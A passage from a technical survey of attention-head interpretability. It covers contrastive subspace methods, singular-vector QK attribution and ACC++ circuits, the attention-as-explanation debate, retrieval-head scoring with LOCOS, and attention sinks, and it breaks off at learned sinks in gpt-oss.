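The attention logit reduces a query and a key to one number. The product q kᵀ keeps more information. It is a table with d_head rows and d_head columns, in which each entry multiplies one number from the query by one number from the key. The entries on the diagonal add up to q · k. To isolate a property, Lee and colleagues average this table over pairs in which the query and key match in that property, and subtract the average over pairs in which they don't:

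ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs

They call ΔC a contrastive covariance, although they don't subtract the means of q and k as a true covariance would.

To see why the subtraction works, suppose that a query and a key each encode an order z and a word w:

q = B₁ z + B₂ w
k = A₁ z′ + A₂ w′

The matrices B and A place the two codes in query space and key space. Multiplying out gives

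q kᵀ = B₁ z z′ᵀ A₁ᵀ + B₁ z w′ᵀ A₂ᵀ + B₂ w z′ᵀ A₁ᵀ + B₂ w w′ᵀ A₂ᵀ

If order and word vary independently around zero, the two mixed terms average to zero. The last term has the same average in both groups, provided that the pairs differ only in whether the order matches, so it cancels. What remains is

ΔC = B₁ (average of z z′ᵀ when matching − average of z z′ᵀ when not) A₁ᵀ

For example, let each code be a single number, either 1 or −1, and let the two word codes have an average product of 0.2 in both groups. The four entries of the table are then:

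| | Order × order | Order × word | Word × order | Word × word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Non-matching pairs | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ΔC | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With real queries and keys, the directions aren't known beforehand. Singular value decomposition finds them by writing ΔC as a sum of terms σ u vᵀ. The vectors u form a basis for the property in query space, and the vectors v form one in key space. Lee and colleagues define the property's rank as the number of singular values σ needed to cover 99% of the sum of all the squared singular values.

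The result depends on how well the pairs isolate the property. For the lexical mechanism, Lee and colleagues copied each prompt and replaced the jam in the box with another object, such as a pen. The box kept its letter and its place in the order, so only the object's name differed.

To find the order subspace, they compared the box in the queried object's place with the boxes in other places. They used the same objects in every prompt, in shuffled order, and always asked about the same one. This contrast is less clean because the matching box always holds the queried object, so the order subspace could include a direction for that object. However, they tested the subspace on prompts about other objects, where such a direction would be of little use.

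### When the head has too few dimensions

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on small attention heads trained on data with known properties. Each of 16 items contained two codes, made of random 1s and −1s, and one of ten labels. A separate vector contained one item's codes in a different embedding. The head had to attend to that item and output its label.

When the head had more dimensions than the two codes combined, the method recovered the length of each code. For a code of three numbers, the queries and keys formed the eight corners of a cube, as expected. Swapping both codes between the keys of two items moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less of it.

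The method failed when the codes needed more dimensions than the head had. Most heads still reached 99% accuracy, but they used some directions for both codes (superposition). The estimated ranks were then wrong, and no subspace belonged to one code alone. This is hard to rule out for a head in Llama because nobody knows how many other properties the head uses.

### Order and word in nine heads

For the box task, Lee and colleagues used 3,000 prompts with nine objects each. They took queries from the last token and keys from the box letters. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance.

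In these heads, the order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3 and the lexical subspace rank 9 or 10. The ranks levelled off as the number of objects grew. Nine places can't all have mutually perpendicular directions in two or three dimensions, so they must be arranged as points in a shared space.

They then tested the subspaces on 1,000 other prompts. On each one, they took the key at the right box and the key at a randomly chosen box, and exchanged the parts that lay in a subspace:

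new k_right = k_right + V Vᵀ (k_other − k_right)
new k_other = k_other + V Vᵀ (k_right − k_other)

The columns of V are the key-side basis vectors, so V Vᵀ keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace. Swapping either the order part or the word part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the parts in random subspaces of the same ranks had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that the heads use both mechanisms. They don't show how much the heads matter for the answer, because the experiment measured where the heads attended, not which box the model named.

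### Splitting the logit

Because the attention logit is linear in the query for a given key, Lee and colleagues split the query into three parts, using the query-side bases U_order and U_lexical:

q_order = P_order q, where P_order = U_order U_orderᵀ
q_lexical = P_lexical (q − q_order), where P_lexical = U_lexical U_lexicalᵀ
q_rest = q − q_order − q_lexical

Taking the dot product of each part with a key, and dividing by √d_head, splits the attention logit at that position:

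ℓ = ℓ_order + ℓ_lexical + ℓ_rest

In an invented example, the head has four dimensions, so √d_head is 2. The query is (2, 4, 2, 0), where the first number represents order and the second represents word.

| Box with | Key | ℓ_order | ℓ_lexical | ℓ_rest | Attention logit | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.046 |
| Jam | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.926 |
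| Pen | (0.5, −0.5, 1, 0) | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.028 |

Removing the lexical part would lower the weight on the jam's box to 0.51, while removing the order part would lower it only to 0.84. The rest makes up a quarter of the logit at that box, but it is equal at all three boxes, so it cancels in the softmax.

In this example the two subspaces are perpendicular. If they overlap, the split depends on which one comes first. Suppose that the query is (3, 4) and the key is (1, 1), that order lies along (1, 0) and word along (0.6, 0.8), and ignore the division by √d_head:

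| Taken out first | ℓ_order | ℓ_lexical | ℓ_rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 3 | 4.48 | −0.48 | 7 |
| Word | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The query points exactly along the word direction, so removing the word component first leaves nothing to attribute to order. Removing the order component first attributes everything the two share to order. It also leaves a remainder, even though the two directions span the plane, because removing the word component afterward reintroduces a small component along the order direction.

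Lee and colleagues take out order first because its subspace is smaller, so any overlap between the subspaces counts as order. Even so, the lexical part of the logit is larger than the order part in the example they show. This may mean the head relies more on the word, but they point out that the lexical subspace also has more dimensions.

Some of the logit in that example belongs to neither subspace. The example is a single prompt and no average is given, so the typical unexplained share isn't known. The unexplained part could include a third mechanism from earlier work, in which the model has already found the answer and the query encodes the box itself. The split also showed partial mistakes that are hard to see after the softmax, with the order part favouring one wrong box and the lexical part favouring another.

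### Categories in filter heads

Lee and colleagues also applied the method to filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. They built 2,000 prompts and chose the three heads that most favoured the requested items. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), the contrastive covariance had rank 1.

This doesn't show that the model represents a category with a single direction. Every prompt behind the "fruits" contrast asks for fruits, so the query should be much the same each time. If it were exactly the same, then

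ΔC = q (average matching key − average non-matching key)ᵀ

which has rank 1 however many dimensions the category occupies in the keys.

The swaps are better evidence that the directions matter. On 1,000 test prompts, Lee and colleagues took two keys, such as those for a fruit and an animal, and swapped their components in the space spanned by all five directions. This moved far more attention than swapping their components in a random five-dimensional subspace. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use something outside these five directions.

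### Directions from the weights alone

A contrast can find only a property that someone thought to look for. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, instead took their directions from each head's weights. They applied singular value decomposition to the QK matrix itself, which splits the attention logit into

s_ij = (1/√d_head) Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

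This gives 64 terms per head for GPT-2 small. Each term pairs one query-side direction with one key-side direction, so there is no table of mixed pairs, unlike with sparse features.

Franco and Crovella treat the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise, and the remaining terms as the signal. If the terms are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and −1.5, the signal is 5 and 3, because the other three add up to zero. In GPT-2 small, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often just 2 or 3. In the indirect-object task, a head that attends to the previous token used mainly one term, and S-inhibition head 8.6 used about six. A duplicate token head used many, which makes sense if it has to compare whole tokens.

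These directions may not correspond to the model's features, because the singular vectors on each side are perpendicular to one another and features needn't be. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when the two agree. They considered a simplified head that should attend only when one feature is present in the query and another in the key. They proved that if the features are spread evenly over all directions, training gives a QK matrix of rank 1 whose singular vectors are exactly those two features.

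A toy model with 20 such pairs learned to make its features nearly perpendicular, and all of them lined up with singular vectors. Real features are spread less evenly. When Franco and colleagues made the toy model's features about as uneven as they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the match between singular vectors and features was tested indirectly. If they match, a few terms should account for the attention. In the indirect-object heads of Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough, and the number fell during training. This sparsity disappeared when the singular vectors were rotated at random and the singular values were left unchanged. The sparsity therefore depends on the head's particular singular vectors, but the test doesn't show what those vectors mean.

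### From single logits to the softmax

The 2024 rule splits the logit at one position, so it can select terms that are equal at every position and don't affect attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, looked for signals that actually cause a head to attend where it does. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes the aim as finding the smallest set of components and the smallest subspace such that, if those components hadn't written to that subspace, the head wouldn't have attended to that position. To include the competing positions, they replaced the logit with relative attention:

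relative attention on j = s_ij − average of the logits at all other positions

Any contribution that is equal at every position now cancels. The measure is still linear, so it splits exactly over components and singular vectors. But the average weights all competing positions equally, while the softmax gives more weight to those with higher logits. Suppose the logits are 4, 3 and −20. The relative attention on the first position is 12.5, mostly because of the third position, which gets practically no attention. Lowering the third logit to −30 would raise the relative attention to 17.5 but leave the attention weights almost unchanged.

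*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* therefore uses the softmax itself, in a method called ACC++. The method first lists every pair of an earlier component and a singular vector as a candidate signal. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small has 118 earlier components (108 heads, nine MLPs and the embedding) and 64 directions, which gives about 7,500 candidates. The 2025 method chose components and directions separately, so it could include a component's output along a direction that mattered only for other components.

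ACC++ then scores each candidate by its effect on the attention weight. It scales all the attention logits up from zero to their real values and adds up the candidate's effect along the way. At each point, the effect is

p_s (c_s − Σ_j p_j c_j)

where p_j is the attention weight of position j at that point, c_j is what the candidate contributes to that position's logit, and s is the attended position. A candidate that contributes equally everywhere scores zero.

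Finally, ACC++ removes candidates one at a time, highest score first, and recomputes the softmax after each removal until the attention weight falls below a threshold. In the indirect-object experiments the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of available positions, or about 0.16 for 16 positions. The removed candidates are the signals. Removing them is enough to stop the head attending, but they may not be the smallest set that does this.

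(For models that rotate queries and keys by position, such as Pythia and Gemma, ACC++ first applies an equivalent change to the stream vectors, so one decomposition per head works at every distance.)

### Circuits for single prompts

Both generations of the method trace a circuit by repeating this search on the heads that supplied the signals, working backwards through the model. In 2024, Franco and Crovella traced GPT-2 small on 256 indirect-object prompts, combined the results, and kept only the most frequent connections. Of the heads that remained, 52% were in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and these made up 69% of that circuit's heads.

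They also tested single connections by removing the signal that one head sent to another. This barely changed the residual stream (the cosine between the old and new streams was generally above 0.999), yet it lowered the logit difference for almost every connection they tested. Strengthening a signal raised the logit difference. Lee and colleagues didn't run this kind of test on the output.

ACC++ produces much smaller circuits than the 2025 method. These are the results for the indirect-object task, averaged over prompts:

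| Model | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ | Interpretable signals, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

For the last column, a language model wrote a short description of each signal based on texts where the signal was strong. A signal counted as interpretable if a language model judge accepted the description significantly more often for such texts than for random ones. This test is easy to pass, since it separates signals from noise but doesn't show that a description is complete or precise.

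Each prompt gets its own circuit, so one can compare prompts that an average would combine. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right name came before or after the other name. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and name mover 9.9 attended to "Kelly" because of it. This cue can't identify the right name when it comes first, and in those prompts head 9.9 used signals with vaguer descriptions of sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied mainly with the wording.

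A similar comparison used English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and genetic distance was 0.88, though it was based on only six pairs of languages.

These circuits have an important gap because ACC++ records which MLP supplied a signal but doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write it.

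### Choosing features or finding them

Choosing a property in advance gives the resulting subspace a testable meaning. The subspace can have several dimensions, and the split shows how much of the logit the property leaves unexplained. But the model may not use that property as a unit. In Lee and colleagues' toy heads with enough dimensions, the model split each code further into independent parts. The subspace for the whole code was correct but didn't reveal these parts.

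Methods without labels can find things nobody had specified, such as the two ways head 9.9 finds a name, but their results are hard to interpret. In Gemma-2 2B, most signals had no description that passed even the low bar. The singular vectors are also perpendicular by construction, so a property with nine or ten dimensions, like the lexical one in Llama, would at best be spread over several of them. Both approaches become less reliable when a head uses more features than it has dimensions, although in Franco and colleagues' toy model most singular vectors still matched features in that case.

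The two groups studied different models and tasks, so it isn't known whether they would find the same directions in the same head. One could test this by measuring how much of Llama's order subspace lies within the span of a few singular vectors of the head's QK matrix. For a new task, it seems sensible to search without labels first and then build a contrast to test what a promising direction means.

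Both approaches also split one head at a time, although Bushnaq and colleagues found behaviours that span several heads. The nine heads in the box task might therefore carry out one shared computation. If so, splitting each head separately would describe the parts of that computation but not show how they combine.

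## Attending to a word and writing an answer: retrieval heads in long documents

QK attribution and the subspace methods explain why a head attends to a position, but neither they nor the attention weight shows how much that position matters for the output. In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights show this in models with a single attention step. The same question came up again when researchers began to look for the heads that find facts in long documents.

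### Is attention an explanation?

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied mostly BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions. An attention step takes a weighted average of the network's states at all the words, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Many earlier papers had shown the attention weights as a heat map and treated the brightest words as the reason for the prediction.

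If that were right, Jain and Wallace argued, the weights should rank words roughly as other measures of importance do. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDb film reviews, attention and a gradient-based measure had an average τ of 0.37, so they agreed on about 69% of pairs. Attention agreed even less with the effect of deleting each word (about 0.30). When a simpler encoder that processes each word separately replaced the BiLSTM, the agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. This is probably because a BiLSTM's state at one word also contains information about its neighbours, so the weight on a position isn't a weight on that word alone.

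Jain and Wallace also argued that different weights should lead to different predictions. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste", in "what a waste of time", and scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They searched for weights that were as different as possible but left the prediction almost unchanged, and found a set that focused on "was" and still gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. "Waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so in their view neither set of weights explains it.

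Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but disputed the second argument. Jain and Wallace had searched for the alternative weights separately on each text, so no trained model had produced them. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many different weightings will give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

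They proposed four tests. The simplest was to give every word the same weight and retrain the model. This barely reduced performance on two news datasets, so those datasets can't show whether attention explains anything. On one of them, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. For patients without diabetes in a dataset of hospital records, attention varied so much that the adversarial weights looked less remarkable.

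For the third test, they trained a whole model to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. On IMDb, the new model's attention differed from the original's by 0.405, on a measure with a maximum of 0.69, while its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average. This supports Jain and Wallace, although the effect was smaller than when Jain and Wallace chose the weights freely for each text.

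The last test was whether the weights are useful to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word without its context, and fixed the weights it gave to the words. These are the F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
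| Original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three of the four datasets, while the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of reviews. Yet the adversary classified IMDb reviews as well as the original model did. It could probably attend to an uninformative word because the recurrent state at that word, which the simple network never receives, contained information from an informative one.

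The trained attention weights do contain information about which words matter, but a heat map of them can't be treated as the only correct explanation of a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a method that trains models to put little weight on words they demonstrably rely on. It also points out that the debate was mostly about BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights.

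### The size of what a head writes

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, took the discussion to transformers. A head's output is a sum of vectors, and the attention weight is only one of two factors in each vector's length. They therefore measured

‖a_ij f(x_j)‖, where f(x_j) = W_O v_j

which is close to the quantity that Elhage and colleagues later plotted. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists this among several improvements inspired by Jain and Wallace's critique.

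As their main example, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to the token that separates two passages, although changing those weights hardly affected the predictions. The vectors from the separator were generally short. The larger the weight on it, the shorter the vector f(x) tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens). The vectors were also shorter for common words than for rare ones, while the average attention weights showed no such pattern.

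A translation model provided an independent check, because people had already marked which German word corresponds to which English word. Choosing the German word with the highest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer, while choosing the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

But a vector's length doesn't show how it affects a prediction. A head could write vectors of the same length from the word "Paris" that raise the logit of "France", lower it, or leave it unchanged.

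### Heads that copy from a long document

In a common test of long-context models, one sentence (the "needle") is hidden in a long, unrelated text (the "haystack"), and the model has to answer a question about it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this test to look for the attention heads that bring the needle into the answer. One of its needles is a recommendation to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day.

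Their detector credits a head with copying a token if two conditions hold at the step where the model generates that token. The position with the head's highest attention weight must lie inside the needle, and the token at that position must be the one that the model generates. The score is then

retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 trials per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

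Only 3 to 6% of heads passed this threshold in models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, while 45 to 73% scored zero. Fine-tuned models mostly kept the retrieval heads of their base model (the scores correlated above 0.8). When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. With only the strongest heads masked, a model might still mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more masked, it made up fluent answers, such as going to the beach.

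Masking retrieval heads also hurt Mistral 7B's performance when it reasoned step by step, but had little effect when it answered the same kinds of question directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning in steps requires the model to keep referring to the question and its own earlier text. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses their definition of a retrieval head.

The definition works because, in copying, the attended token and the written token are the same. If a document mentions Paris and the answer should be a country, a head might attend to "Paris" and raise the logit of "France". The head has retrieved the relevant information, but the detector doesn't count it because "Paris" and "France" are different tokens.

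*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* measured the problem on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions depend on the meaning of the needle rather than its wording. The top head's average retrieval score fell from 0.97 on literal questions to 0.03 on NoLiMa. Models still answered some of these questions, so some heads must have supplied the information.

### From attention weight to logit contribution

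To include what a head writes, one can split its direct contribution to the answer's logit by position. At the step t where the model generates the answer token y, the head adds Σ_j a_tj W_O v_j to the residual stream. Multiplying by the unembedding row of y gives

u_y · Σ_j a_tj W_O v_j = Σ_j a_tj (u_y · W_O v_j)

and each term of the sum belongs to one position:

φ_j = a_tj (u_y · W_O v_j)

The attention weight comes from the QK circuit, and the factor in brackets comes from the OV circuit. Ferrando and colleagues summed the same terms over all the heads in a layer.

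Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, had already split single heads this way in Pythia-2.8b, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads contributed to the answer almost entirely from the subject, "The Colosseum", and raised the logits of facts about it, including "Rome". Others contributed from "is in the country of" and raised the logits of many countries, regardless of the subject. A third group did both, which would not have been visible from each head's total contribution. The subject heads raised facts about the subject even when those facts didn't answer the prompt. For example, one raised "basketball" on a prompt about Michael Jordan's country.

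For retrieval, the LOCOS paper (the name is short for Logit-Contribution Scoring) illustrates the difference with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki":

| Head | Attention weight | Written towards "Yuki" per unit of attention | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | about 0 | about 0 |
| B | 0.08 | about 16 | 1.3 |

Ranking the heads by their attention to the passage would put head A first, although A adds nothing to the answer. Wu and colleagues' detector would count neither head, because it requires the attended token to match the output token, and "Eiffel Tower" doesn't match "Yuki".

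A head may also raise "Yuki" from every position in the document, for instance because it favours names in general. LOCOS therefore compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of n tokens in a text of N tokens,

Φ⁺ = sum of φ_j over the needle
Φ⁻ = n / (N − n) × sum of φ_j over all other positions
score = average of (Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) over all correct answer tokens

The factor n / (N − n) scales the contribution of the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. In the paper's worked example, which uses invented but typical numbers, a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the logit. The other 2,988 tokens contribute a total of 58.3, but only 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores about 4.5 on this step. Per token, the needle contributes about 20 times as much as the rest.

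This contrast removes whatever a head writes equally from every position. It doesn't replace a logit difference, though, because a head that raises the logits of all names equally, but only when it attends to the needle, would still get a high score for the answer "Yuki".

### Removing the highest-scoring heads

The researchers scored heads on NoLiMa texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, much shorter than Wu and colleagues' longest texts, and then tested the highest-scoring heads on 800 other trials. They disabled a head by replacing its query with an average query from 50 trials. The head's attention could then no longer depend on the question, but the head still wrote its OV circuit's output for the positions it attended to.

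They measured answers by ROUGE-L, which here is the length of the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the right answer, in the same order, divided by the length of the right answer. With all its heads intact, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.401. The table shows its score after the removal of the top heads according to each method:

| Method | 5 heads removed | 50 heads removed |
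|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, from literal trials | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, from NoLiMa trials | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The other models were Qwen3-14B and 32B, Gemma-3-12B and 27B, and OLMo-3.1-32B. Removing the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the scores of five of the six models close to zero, and that of Qwen3-32B to about 0.1.

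Unlike the older detector, LOCOS includes what the head writes and compares the needle with the rest of the text. Computing the same contrast with the attention weight in place of φ separates the effects of these two changes. On Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads by this attention-only score left ROUGE-L at 0.148. The contrast alone therefore accounts for about half of the drop from 0.292 with the older detector to 0.000 with LOCOS, and the OV circuit accounts for the rest.

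Including the OV circuit in the score didn't help on every model. Removing the heads selected by LOCOS did more damage than removing those selected by the attention-only score on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, and the two were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only score did better when the researchers removed many heads. Removing 20 heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118 with the attention-only score, compared with 0.369 with LOCOS. Attention to the needle is therefore often a good guide to which heads matter, even on non-literal questions, as long as the score doesn't require the attended token to match the answer.

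A score of 0.000 could also mean that the model had stopped working altogether. The researchers checked for this with questions about which country a city is in, 100 popular factual questions, and sums such as 47 + 23. Accuracy stayed near its original level. To add two numbers, the model has to move both from earlier in the prompt, so the stable accuracy on sums shows that these heads aren't needed for everything that requires reading the context. But the control prompts are all short, so they don't show whether the model can still use a long text in ways other than finding a passage.

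Removing the LOCOS heads also lowered scores on the literal needle test in five of the six models, though by less, so the heads weren't specific to non-literal questions either. On two other long-context benchmarks, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the heads, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20. But removing LOCOS heads lowered accuracy more than removing any other set of heads tested in only 6 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On MuSiQue, one of the two benchmarks, removing Wu and colleagues' heads lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and OLMo, perhaps because its questions require both copying and inference.

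### The circularity objection

LOCOS selects heads that directly raise the right answer's logit. Removing them takes away some of that contribution, so the logit may fall whether or not the heads have anything to do with retrieval. On this view, removing any heads with large enough contributions to the answer would have had a similar effect.

The researchers respond by pointing to the 50 heads with the most negative scores. They report that these heads also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but mainly from text outside the needle. Removing them had about as little effect as removing random heads, so the researchers conclude that the source of the contribution matters, not just its size.

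A score can be negative for two reasons, which weakens this control. A head may raise the answer's logit using tokens outside the needle, or it may attend to the needle and lower the answer's logit, as a copy-suppressing head would. The paper's algebra includes the second case. Removing a head of the second kind should raise the right answer's logit, which could offset the harm from removing heads of the first kind.

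The researchers' method of disabling heads may also have left some of the bottom-ranked ones working. Replacing a head's query with an average one mainly disrupts heads whose attention depends on the question. A head that gathers small contributions from the whole document, or attends to much the same positions whatever the question, could still write nearly the same vector. A stronger test would take heads that raise the answer's logit mainly through tokens outside the needle and replace their outputs rather than their queries.

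The two extra benchmarks are better evidence against circularity, since the researchers chose the heads without using those benchmarks' answers. The attention-only score is also better evidence, since it never uses the answer's unembedding row and still identified damaging heads in most models.

### Small overlap with activation patching

The researchers also used activation patching to look for important heads in two models. They took one head's output from a run with the needle and inserted it into a run where the needle was missing or its words were scrambled. They then measured how much the right answer's logit rose relative to that of its strongest competitor.

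The ten highest-scoring heads by this measure included only two of the top ten LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. Two random sets of ten would share less than one head on average, so the methods overlap more than chance would predict, but not enough for one to replace the other. Some disagreement is expected because LOCOS measures a direct effect, while patching measures a total effect. Patching therefore also detects heads that work by changing where later heads attend, like the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. But it can miss heads that affect the answer only in combination, because it restores one head at a time.

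The paper therefore advises treating the top LOCOS heads as important as a group, without assuming that each one matters. If removing 50 heads destroys retrieval, 15 of them may have been responsible and the other 35 irrelevant.

Part of the disagreement may come from what φ leaves out. Like any direct measure, it does not account for changes that later layers make to a head's output. It also omits the final normalisation, whose learned vector γ can change how heads rank.

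These omissions matter most for early heads. In Gemma-3-12B, several of the top LOCOS heads are in the very first layer, and patching didn't identify them. They might contribute only together with other heads, or later layers might erase what they write, as with head 0.2 of GELU-4L. The paper's results don't distinguish between these explanations. Measuring how much of the heads' output remains in the final residual stream would help to do so.

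For most of the models, LOCOS places its top heads late in the network, where the assumption is most likely to hold. A direct measure tends to favour late heads, but activation patching also found its top heads in the upper layers of both models. A version of φ corrected with a tuned lens gave similar results on Gemma-3-27B, though it added two heads from layer 11. The correction only partly explained why attention alone had done better on that model. Removing the corrected version's top heads did more damage than removing plain LOCOS's when the researchers removed many heads, but less when they removed few. A tuned lens is also trained on whole residual streams, so it may not correctly describe what later layers do with one head's output.

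Splitting contributions by position can score heads too low when they move the answer in several steps, and no correction to the unembedding can fix this. Chughtai and colleagues warn that in longer texts, a model may move information to intermediate tokens before using it. For example, one head might copy the answer from the needle to the end of the question, and a later head might copy it from there to the output. LOCOS would count the second head's contribution as coming from outside the needle and lower its score. It wouldn't score the first head's copying at all, because that happened before the model began to answer.

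## How attention sinks, caps and normalisation change the readings

The formulas so far mostly describe attention as Vaswani and colleagues defined it in 2017. Recent open models add gates, caps, rotations and extra normalisation, and each of these changes how an analyst must split a logit. The softmax itself causes another complication, which predates these additions.

### Why the first token gets so much attention

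A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so the head must assign weight even when no earlier position contains anything relevant. Much of that weight usually goes to the first position, which Xiao and colleagues (2023) named the attention sink. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), lists similar sinks in BERT, vision transformers and multimodal models.

The causal mask makes the first position a suitable attention sink. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later position can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself. Its state therefore depends only on that token. If every text opens with the same marker, the head computes the same key and value there each time, and training can make that value nearly zero.

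*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) works out what follows. Number the positions from 0 and set v_0 to zero. Then

head output at i = (1 − a_i0) Σ_(j≥1) ã_ij W_O v_j

where ã_ij are the weights that the softmax would give if the first position didn't exist. The factor in front acts as a gate on the whole head:

1 − a_i0 = sigmoid(log Σ_(j≥1) exp(s_ij) − s_i0)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In this invented example, a head can attend to the first token or to two words, A and B:

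| Attention logits (first token, A, B) | Weight on first token | Weight on A | Weight on B | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.946 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| 0, 3, 1 | 0.042 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.96 |
| 6, 6, 4 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.53 |

A gets 7.4 times as much attention as B in every row, but the head's output is about 18 times as large in the second row as in the first. An analyst therefore has to explain both how much attention the sink leaves for the words and how that attention is divided among them.

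The third row adds 3 to the logits of both words. This constant cancels between A and B but not against the first token, so it opens the gate from 0.05 to 0.53. A QK attribution term that is equal at all the words can therefore matter a great deal if it is absent at the sink. The sink's logit is simpler to split than other attention logits. With a fixed opening marker, the key never changes, so the logit is linear in the query and one can list the query-side features that close the gate.

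### Does the sink carry information?

Xiao and colleagues also found that a model processing a long stream of text breaks down if the first few tokens are dropped from its memory, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts. Dropping the first token also removes it from the softmax, which increases the attention weights on the remaining tokens, so the breakdown does not by itself show that the dropped tokens contain something important. In the first row of the table, the sink's value vector is zero, yet dropping the sink would make the head's output almost 19 times larger. Setting the sink's value vector to zero while leaving its attention weight unchanged would test whether it carries information.

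*BOS Summary* (2026) lists several accounts of the sink, including one that links it to unusually large activations in a few dimensions and one that treats it as a way for heads to do nothing. It also cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. Some of the work it reviews covers vision-language models, where sinks also form on image patches, and a patch later in the sequence can hold information about what came before it. In a causal text model, the first position can't hold information about the rest of the prompt, although a head may still write a constant vector from it in varying amounts. If the text begins with an ordinary word instead of a start marker, that vector depends on the word.

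### Learned sinks

OpenAI's open gpt-oss models (2025) give every head a sink of its own, in the form of a learned number b in the denominator of the softmax:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_m exp(s_im))

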